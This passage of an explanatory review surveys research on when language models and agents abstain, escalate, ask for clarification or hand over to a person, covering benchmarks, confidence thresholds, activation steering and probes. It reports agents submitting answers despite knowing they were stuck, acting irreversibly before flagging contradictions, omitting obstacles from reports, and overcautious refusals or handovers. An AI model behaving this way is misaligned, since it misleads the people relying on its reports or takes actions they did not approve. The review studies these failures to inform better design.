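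Telling models to point out false assumptions didn't solve the problem either. When Wagner tried this, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the questions with false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% and 78%, respectively. A similar instruction worked much better in Li and Gu's test, probably because those models could find a missing number by checking the problem itself. To recognize a false premise, a model often has to know something that the question doesn't mention.

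Separate thresholds for answerability and answer confidence can help. Wagner set limits on how many unanswerable questions a model could answer and how many wrong answers it could give. Within those limits, Llama kept 12 of 16 right answers with both thresholds, but only 5 with the answer confidence threshold alone. Sixteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. The answerability score also came from inside the model, which most companies that rent a model over the internet can't access.

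## How agents use a tool for asking or handing over

An agent that can ask a person a question or hand over a task has to detect when it is unsure while it works, before it does something it can't undo.

### Thresholds for escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran their escalation test on eight models, using records of human decisions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic Wikipedia comments and film preferences. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases, such as 91% for loan applicants with a credit score above 700.

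Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as its implicit threshold:

| | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
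| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% comes from extending the line. If a model escalates 90% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60%, and 70% of cases at a stated accuracy of 90%, the line reaches 50% escalation at a stated accuracy of 120%. Such a model hands over most cases even when its prediction is very likely to be right.

Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger model is more cautious in the Qwen3.5 family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not mention costs. By the cost rule, GPT-5-mini's 53% suits a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's 91% suits one where it costs 11 times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept the same prompt would get an agent that behaves as if errors had become five times as expensive.

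The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without a stated accuracy in the prompt. For example, if a model escalates 30% of a group of loan applications both when the prompt gives no accuracy figure and when it gives 85%, its implied estimate is 85%. The implied estimate was too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B mostly underestimated their accuracy.

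GPT-5-mini underestimates its accuracy on loans and overestimates it on Wikipedia comments. These errors nearly cancel in its average, but both lead to bad decisions. Suppose it is right on 85% of a group of loans but estimates 47%, which is 38 points too low, and is right on 60% of a group of comments but estimates 87%, which is 27 points too high. Its threshold for acting alone is 53%, so it would send most of the loans to a person, although it usually gets them right, and act on most of the comments, although it gets 40% of them wrong.

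These estimates assume that the stated accuracy affects only a model's confidence. The subject of the decision may also affect how often a model escalates. In a separate test with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of cases, even though it matched people's choices 61% of the time, above its threshold of 56%. Removing the accuracy figure changed the escalation rate by three points or less for five of the six models in that test.

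### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

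Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Longer reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model predicted more accurately but escalated less. GPT-5-mini benefited from either change alone, perhaps because even its lowest reasoning setting allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

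Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made nearly every decision correctly, including those about films, which the training had left out.

But the model had learned to do arithmetic with a probability supplied in the prompt. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model followed the same steps with an invented accuracy, typically 75% to 85%, and its share of correct decisions on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. Even that figure overstates the model's ability, because when an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, almost any estimate leads to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much, only 48% to 68% of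 the decisions were correct. The hard part is getting a reliable probability for each case, since a product that had one could apply the threshold in ordinary code.

### Asking for missing information

The models in those tests had to decide at a fixed point whether to escalate, but an agent doing longer work has to find that point itself. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this ability with 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require an SQL database query.

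They started from tasks that leading models could usually do, then added three to five gaps to each. In 42% of the gaps, the task left out necessary information, such as what "quick" meant in a request for the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions. The agent had a tool for asking a person, played by another language model. If a question addressed one of the gaps, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant.

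In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
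| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Trinh and colleagues reported that, across both kinds of task combined, agents succeeded 75% to 89% of the time with full information and 4% to 24% of the time when they had to decide whether to ask.

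The last two columns of the table correspond to flag recall and flag precision. The researchers combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If it resolves 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%.

Success falls further than the models' record on single gaps would suggest because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks. GPT-5.4 did much better than this calculation would predict, so the gaps it resolved were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

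The choice of tasks also makes asking more important than it usually is. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool, so a sensible guess almost never worked. In ordinary work, a sensible guess often works, and a person may prefer a reasonable default to being asked. The results show that these models often miss gaps that matter, but not how often such gaps arise in practice.

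When Claude Opus 4.6 had just the task description and the tool for asking, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it also had access to the database. Most gaps did not become visible until the model looked at the data, so a product that lets it ask questions only at the start would miss many of them.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a mistaken belief and rarely used the tool. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude sometimes recognized the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Another language model classified these failures, so the percentage is approximate.

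Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A further reward at the end depended on the share of gaps the model resolved. On new tasks, the trained model resolved more gaps, asked more relevant questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than a list of typical gaps in one field.

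### The same task with and without a reason to stop

Every task in that benchmark contained something worth asking about, so it couldn't show whether an agent would complete a clear task without asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act when they should and stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one task, the agent has everything it needs. In the other, a detail in the instruction, the tools or the data means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

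On average, the 17 models handled both tasks in a pair correctly 45.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. If success on the two kinds of task were unrelated, models would get about 48% of pairs right (80.6% × 59.1%), which is close to the actual average. Within a model, the correlation between the two averaged −0.10. Knowing that a model can do a task is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will notice when it shouldn't.

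Gemini and Claude tied for the top score but had different strengths. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4% of the others. Claude scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model better at holding back than at acting. A company that wants few interruptions would therefore choose Gemini, while one more worried about wrong actions would choose Claude.

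Models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when two sources in its environment disagreed. A missing tool is hard to overlook, but an agent can read one of two conflicting records and continue without comparing them. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information.

Under the cost rule, models should be more cautious when mistakes do more harm, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that they were. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. This comparison is only a rough test of the rule, because the prompts didn't specify how much a mistake would matter, and false information can also do harm.

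To pass, the agent had to hold back and say that it was doing so. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, it took no critical action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. In 19.7%, it took the action, and in another 2.6%, it acted and then said that it had declined. Some of these failures came from checking too late. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, asking the user for clarification could no longer save the reservation.

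Language models generated the tasks, and each model tested attempted each task only once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed, so faulty tasks can explain only a small part of the failures.

### Conflicting sources

An agent that sees two sources disagree can search further or tell the user that the answer is uncertain. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents do either. One part of the study used research questions on which a model had given a wrong answer without tools and kept to it when asked again. The agent then worked on each question with search and other tools, which could turn up evidence against that answer.

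The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had recognized a conflict and whether its final reply acknowledged any uncertainty. They report the second result only for wrong answers, so it is a form of flag recall.

Recognizing a conflict often did not lead to a warning. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% for recognizing conflicts, on a measure that combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. It answered about 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrongly and acknowledged uncertainty in none of those answers. A 90% score requires recognizing at least 82% of the conflicts, so the agent must have recognized the conflict in at least 30 of the questions it got wrong.

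Some other results rest on very few cases. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, Claude Code acknowledged uncertainty in one of its only two wrong answers (50%). It is also difficult to judge whether a reply acknowledges uncertainty. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on this in 72% of 50 cases.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows what happened on MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents:

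| | Wrong answers that acknowledged uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

The models could evidently express doubts that they had been leaving out. For GPT-5, wrong answers without a warning fell from roughly 69% of all questions to 30%, while accuracy fell by about 7 points. That would be worthwhile for a user who can check the doubtful answers. But an agent that added a warning to every reply would get a perfect score on this measure, so the table can't show whether the agents added warnings mainly to wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether the drops in accuracy could be due to chance.

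### Stopping when only a person can help

Sometimes the evidence leaves no doubt that an agent is stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. For each lasting fault, they specified what evidence would establish it, such as a failed edit followed by a check of who owns the folder, so they could measure how long an agent continued after seeing that evidence.

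Eight models had up to 80 steps per task. When the fault required outside help, they collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. The researchers then ran the same tasks with a tool for handing over to a person:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
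| Runs that reached a limit, usually the 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The tool came with instructions to use it for lasting faults, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. Without the tool, agents could still end a run by reporting that they had not been able to verify their work. Giving them an explicit option to hand over and telling them when to use it made them much more likely to stop.

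The tool's effect depended heavily on the model. The share of runs that reached a limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached a limit even without the tool, but they stopped sooner with it. Qwen3-Coder-30B handed over in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting fault. It still rarely ran out of steps, because it usually ended by submitting its work as unverified, which is honest but doesn't ask anyone to fix the fault.

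Chen and colleagues instead gave this model a simple program that watched for patterns of failed actions. When it found one, it reminded the model to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed handover ticket. On a separate set of tasks with lasting faults, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When the model handed over, the researchers removed the fault and let it continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults hardly changed. Software can therefore prompt a handover without relying on the model to notice the problem when the problem, unlike a misread invoice date, leaves clear traces in the record of the run.

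Making handovers easier also led to some unnecessary ones. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Terra's success rate on these temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

### What a handover leaves out

A person who takes over needs to know what went wrong and how far the agent got. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 handover tickets without showing it which model wrote each one. Nearly all the tickets fully described the fault, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% described the agent's progress only in part, leaving out details such as which changes it had made or whether it had tested them. In total, 74.1% of the tickets gave the recipient enough information to act.

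Models that handed over often didn't always write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ticket in 82.0% of runs with a lasting fault, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 19.7% and 86.9%. Terra, which judged the tickets, gave its own the highest rating, 92.1%, so it may have favored its own style. A form with separate fields for completed changes, remaining work and test results would address the most common omission.

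An agent can also finish without mentioning that something blocked part of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well on most other alignment tests, so a general improvement in a model's behavior may not include better reporting of obstacles. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

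Instructions can also make an agent less likely to ask. The news site The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol can be more likely to press on without checking with the user when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. A developer who tells an agent to keep going until the task is done should also tell it when to stop and ask.

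## What happens inside the model when it reports doubt

A model's replies don't show whether it abstained because its confidence was low or because the topic was obscure or the question unusual. To find out, researchers can compare abstentions with the model's token probabilities, or change its internal state while it runs and see whether it abstains more.

### A confidence signal and a threshold

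*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes abstention as a process with two stages. First the model forms an answer and some level of confidence in it. Then it compares that confidence with a threshold and either answers or abstains. The comparison may be inexact, so the researchers treat it as a probability:

chance of abstaining = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((C − T) ÷ τ))

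C is the confidence, T is the threshold and τ (tau) sets how gradual the boundary is. When C equals T, the model has a 50% chance of abstaining. With a threshold of 75% and a τ of 2 points, the model abstains 92% of the time at 70% confidence and 8% of the time at 80%. If τ is 20 points, those rates become 56% and 44%, so the threshold hardly matters for answers near it. Flags can be inconsistent because C is uninformative, because T differs between models or prompts, or because τ is large.

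The four-phase experiment used SimpleQA's factual questions, turned into multiple choice with three wrong options that a small model wrote. In phase 1, the model had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, then asked for a confidence rating in a separate request. In phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In phase 3, they altered one model's internal state. In phase 4, they stated a threshold in the prompt, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

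The confidence figures come from phase 1 because token probabilities change once a prompt offers the option to abstain. In phase 4, GPT-4o's token confidence alone nearly determined whether it abstained, because the stated threshold had already shifted the probabilities. A developer who wants a confidence measure that doesn't depend on the threshold should therefore get it from a request that doesn't mention one.

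The researchers also corrected the token probabilities, which were too extreme. They divided the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek-V3, which had been extremely overconfident.

### What GPT-4o gained and lost by abstaining

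GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it was right on 30.0% of the questions, wrong on 13.4%, and abstained on 56.6%. Per 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Abstaining removed a net 229 errors and 337 correct answers. The figures are net because some answers also changed between phases. In 82% of cases, GPT-4o still ranked its first choice highest among the four options.

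If GPT-4o had abstained on 566 questions at random, it would have removed about 205 errors, only 24 fewer than it actually did. If we ignore the answers that changed, its abstentions work like a flag with 40% precision and 63% recall, and 31% of the remaining answers are wrong, compared with 36% when it had to answer every question. At the invoice example's prices of $1 per review and $4 per error, accepting every answer would cost $1,452, reviewing only the abstentions would cost $1,102, and reviewing everything would cost $1,000.

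The prompt encouraged caution. It included the advice "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

Abstention did follow token confidence, however. The researchers also tested the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, but confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. They estimated GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77% and τ at about 20 points. With those values, GPT-4o would abstain on 73% of questions at 57% confidence and still on 27% at 97% confidence. The threshold is uncertain, since the published coefficients for a simpler fit using only confidence give 56%.

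The gradual boundary helps explain why abstentions that follow confidence caught so few extra errors. GPT-4o's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.746 on the test questions (the paper's other figure, 0.90, is for the calibration step), while its abstentions, treated as a flag, had an AUROC of about 0.55. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a sharp threshold that flagged 566 answers would have caught about 285 errors, instead of the 229 that the abstentions caught.

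The other models had different thresholds:

| | Right when it had to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their conclusion that models use confidence to decide when to abstain therefore applies only to the other four models, which abstained often enough to study. A company whose model behaves like Llama would get very few flags from the same prompt.

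### Activation steering

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. The researchers tested for a causal link with activation steering, which requires access to a model's internals, so they used Gemma 3, an open model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Steering means adding chosen numbers to one layer's activations while the model runs and observing how the model's behavior changes.

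To find a direction in Gemma's activations that runs from hesitant to confident, the researchers took questions it had answered correctly. They picked 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred its answer. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the hesitant average from the confident one. Because all the answers were correct, the direction doesn't reflect differences in accuracy. On 500 other questions, they then shifted Gemma's activations either way along this direction, by at most 6% of their usual size.

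Changing Gemma's internal signal changes whether it abstains. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of the questions, but this rose to 66.5% with the strongest push toward hesitation and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence.

Steering the signal changed how often Gemma answered much more than how often its answers were right. Gemma was right in 59.2% of its answers when it was steered furthest toward hesitation and 53.7% when it was steered furthest toward confidence. Steering toward confidence produced 595 more answers per 1,000 questions, and about 51% of those extra answers were right.

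The evidence is less clear on which of the two stages the steering changed. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so a large enough shift away from abstention was itself a decision to answer. The steering direction also came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may have directly pushed Gemma toward or away from the abstention option.

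### A threshold in the prompt

In phase 4, the researchers tested whether models would use a threshold chosen for them. They told each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing the estimate down, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions they would decline.

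If a model follows the instruction exactly and is 80% confident, it should switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold passes 80%. The table shows the threshold at which each model, at 80% confidence, abstained half the time:

| | Stated threshold | τ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 39 points |
| Qwen3 80B | 67% | 29 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31 points |

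All four models were more cautious than the instruction required. With 80% confidence and a stated threshold of 60%, GPT-4o should answer, but according to the fitted curve it would abstain 61% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the right threshold, but its abstention rate changes so gradually with confidence that it would still abstain 40% of the time.

Models answered too often in other experiments by Kalai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The prompts in those experiments stated a penalty for errors, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. In this experiment, the models received the threshold directly, and there was no stated penalty for asking the oracle.

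Gemma's row comes from the most favorable of 20 paraphrased prompts written by another model. The researchers chose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always abstain. With seven of the 20, Gemma abstained less than 80% of the time at that threshold. With the original wording, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma can follow a stated threshold, but a developer can't assume that it will do so with a given wording.

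### Why a poorer signal predicts abstention

The models' stated confidence predicted correctness less well than their token confidence, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Recalibrating GPT-4o's ratings to match their accuracy on other questions cut its calibration error from 0.266 to 0.001 but left its AUROC at 0.546, close to chance.

Yet stated confidence improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even when those predictions already used token confidence. If stated confidence contains so little information about whether an answer is right, it must contain other information related to the decision to abstain.

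Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's reported confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. Kumaran, who also led the earlier study, had models answer a question and rate their confidence in separate requests. Neither request mentioned abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and had to either give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Each confidence score can then be used to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it.

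Across four models working without step-by-step reasoning and two sets of questions, the AUROC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence. This table shows both outcomes for the SimpleQA questions, with stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Stated confidence: right | Stated confidence: stood by it | Token confidence: right | Token confidence: stood by it |
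|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.606 | 0.842 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.629 | 0.879 | 0.734 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.555 | 0.780 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.508 | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.635 |

Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap for GPT-4o's stated confidence is 0.842 − 0.606, or about 0.24. Across all the models, question sets, prompts and rating formats in the study, the gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for token confidence. But on these questions, token confidence had a gap of 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemma 3, so the contrast between the two measures is less clear in some models than it is on average.

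The wording of the abstention request affected the number of abstentions more than the gap. The standard prompt again included the "better to be safe than sorry" advice. Removing this advice cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72.2% to 34.6% but barely changed the gap for its stated confidence. The abstentions also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.60 with the advice and 0.59 without it.

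### Testing the obvious alternative

A gap of this kind doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives half its answers 60% confidence and the other half 90%, and keeps an answer only if its confidence is above 75%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 60% answers are right and some of the 90% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.30, even though the model's confidence estimates only correctness.

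Kumaran therefore separated stated confidence into two parts. The first is the value that a straight line fitted to the data predicts from an answer's token confidence. The second, the residual, is the actual rating minus that prediction, so it is positive when the model states more confidence than the line predicts. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict neither outcome.

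When models rated their confidence in words, the part of the rating that token confidence could not predict still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that stated confidence could not predict still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

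In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher residuals. Kumaran treats this reversal as especially strong evidence, but it may occur because the ratings bunch at a few values. Suppose a model gives a rating of 95 to two answers, the first with token confidence of 90% and the second with 50%. The line predicts a higher rating for the first, so its residual is lower. Among answers with the same rating, the residual simply rises as token confidence falls.

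One extreme case fits this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to 98.6% of its answers. Its token confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. The residual had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would result from reversing the token-confidence ranking. A separate analysis that used all the confidence measures together gives better support for the result that stated confidence adds little about correctness. Token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the combined measures' power to predict correctness, while the median contribution unique to a stated measure was 2%.

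The argument that noise would predict neither outcome also has a problem. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of chess. It will state too much confidence in its chess answers and stand by too many of them. The residual will then predict its decisions but not its accuracy, even though the model has only a single, mistaken estimate of how likely it is to be right. The analysis can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a misjudgment that affects both the model's stated confidence and its decisions.

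Under either explanation, a product that asks a model for its confidence and then asks whether to submit the answer does not get two independent checks. Both replies may be positive because of the same mistake.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the test on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI) and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode. The questions came from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, the hard part of SuperGPQA (a graduate-level set) and Humanity's Last Exam. Kumaran gave each model its own reasoning again when it rated its confidence and when it decided whether to keep its answer.

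Stated confidence had a positive decision-truth gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120B's confidence was a useful predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.77, but it predicted the decision better, with an AUROC of 0.96. The only negative gap was −0.08, for Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash had gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 on the two easier sets, which could be due to chance, and larger gaps of 0.15 on SuperGPQA and 0.09 on Humanity's Last Exam.

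Token confidence is a weaker standard of comparison for these models, because a reasoning model has usually settled on one option by the time it writes its answer and gives that option a probability near 100%. Kumaran tried to avoid this by interrupting the reasoning near its end and reading the probabilities there or, for SuperGPQA, just after the reasoning. Stated confidence still predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison. Replacing stated confidence with token confidence is therefore reasonable for the older models in this study but not for reasoning models in general.

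All four reasoning models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the confidence they required before answering could be far too low. Qwen3 got 8.8% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam right but abstained on only 25.1%, even with the cautious prompt.

### Activations before and after the answer

Both studies also used probes to look for confidence in the activations themselves. A probe is a simple statistical model that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right.

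*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied probes to Gemma 3's internal state just before the model answered. The probes accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. The two kinds of confidence overlapped only partly, so each seems to capture a different part of the same internal state. That state predicted correctness poorly (AUROC 0.59). It also contained information about whether Gemma would later abstain that neither kind of confidence showed, but the researchers couldn't determine what that information was.

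Kumaran looked at the point just after the answer, before the model had received any request to stand by it or abstain:

| AUROC of the best probe | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would abstain | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Gemma 4's activations fell into two fairly distinct groups. The smaller group made up 15.7% of the questions, almost the same as the share on which the model later abstained (15.3%). Something close to a yes-or-no decision was already present before abstaining came up, and it formed mostly after the model had read the options and answered. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes' AUROC was only 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness.

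These results suggest that a company running an open model could use the model's internals to better predict when it will abstain, but not whether its answers are correct. In Gemma 4, stated and token confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, and the probe raised that to 0.94. The probe predicted correctness no better than the combined confidence measures did. These were simple probes on factual questions, so a different method or task might reveal more.

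Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token confidence. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. Steering along the part specific to token confidence also changed abstention, so neither signal alone controls the decision. The test covered 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

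The experiments don't show why a model's stated confidence is more closely related to its decision than to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran suggests that training may reward a suitable tone and level of caution without checking them against the correctness of the answer. Calibration training tries to add that check.

### A default "can't answer" circuit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another. One group of features represents being unable to answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and they lead the model to decline. Other features respond to familiar people and things and suppress this group.

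The model's default is to say it doesn't know. A familiar name switches that default off, so the model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The default stays on when the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Recognizing his name had apparently suppressed the default, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written. In the two-stage account, the confidence signal came from familiarity with the person instead of knowledge of the paper.

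This is one way a model can be wrong without showing any doubt. It also suggests that some missed errors will involve well-known names, which a reviewer might be least inclined to check. The evidence comes from a few examples of fact recall in one 2024 model. Reading a total from an invoice is a different task, and a familiar vendor's name may have no such effect there.

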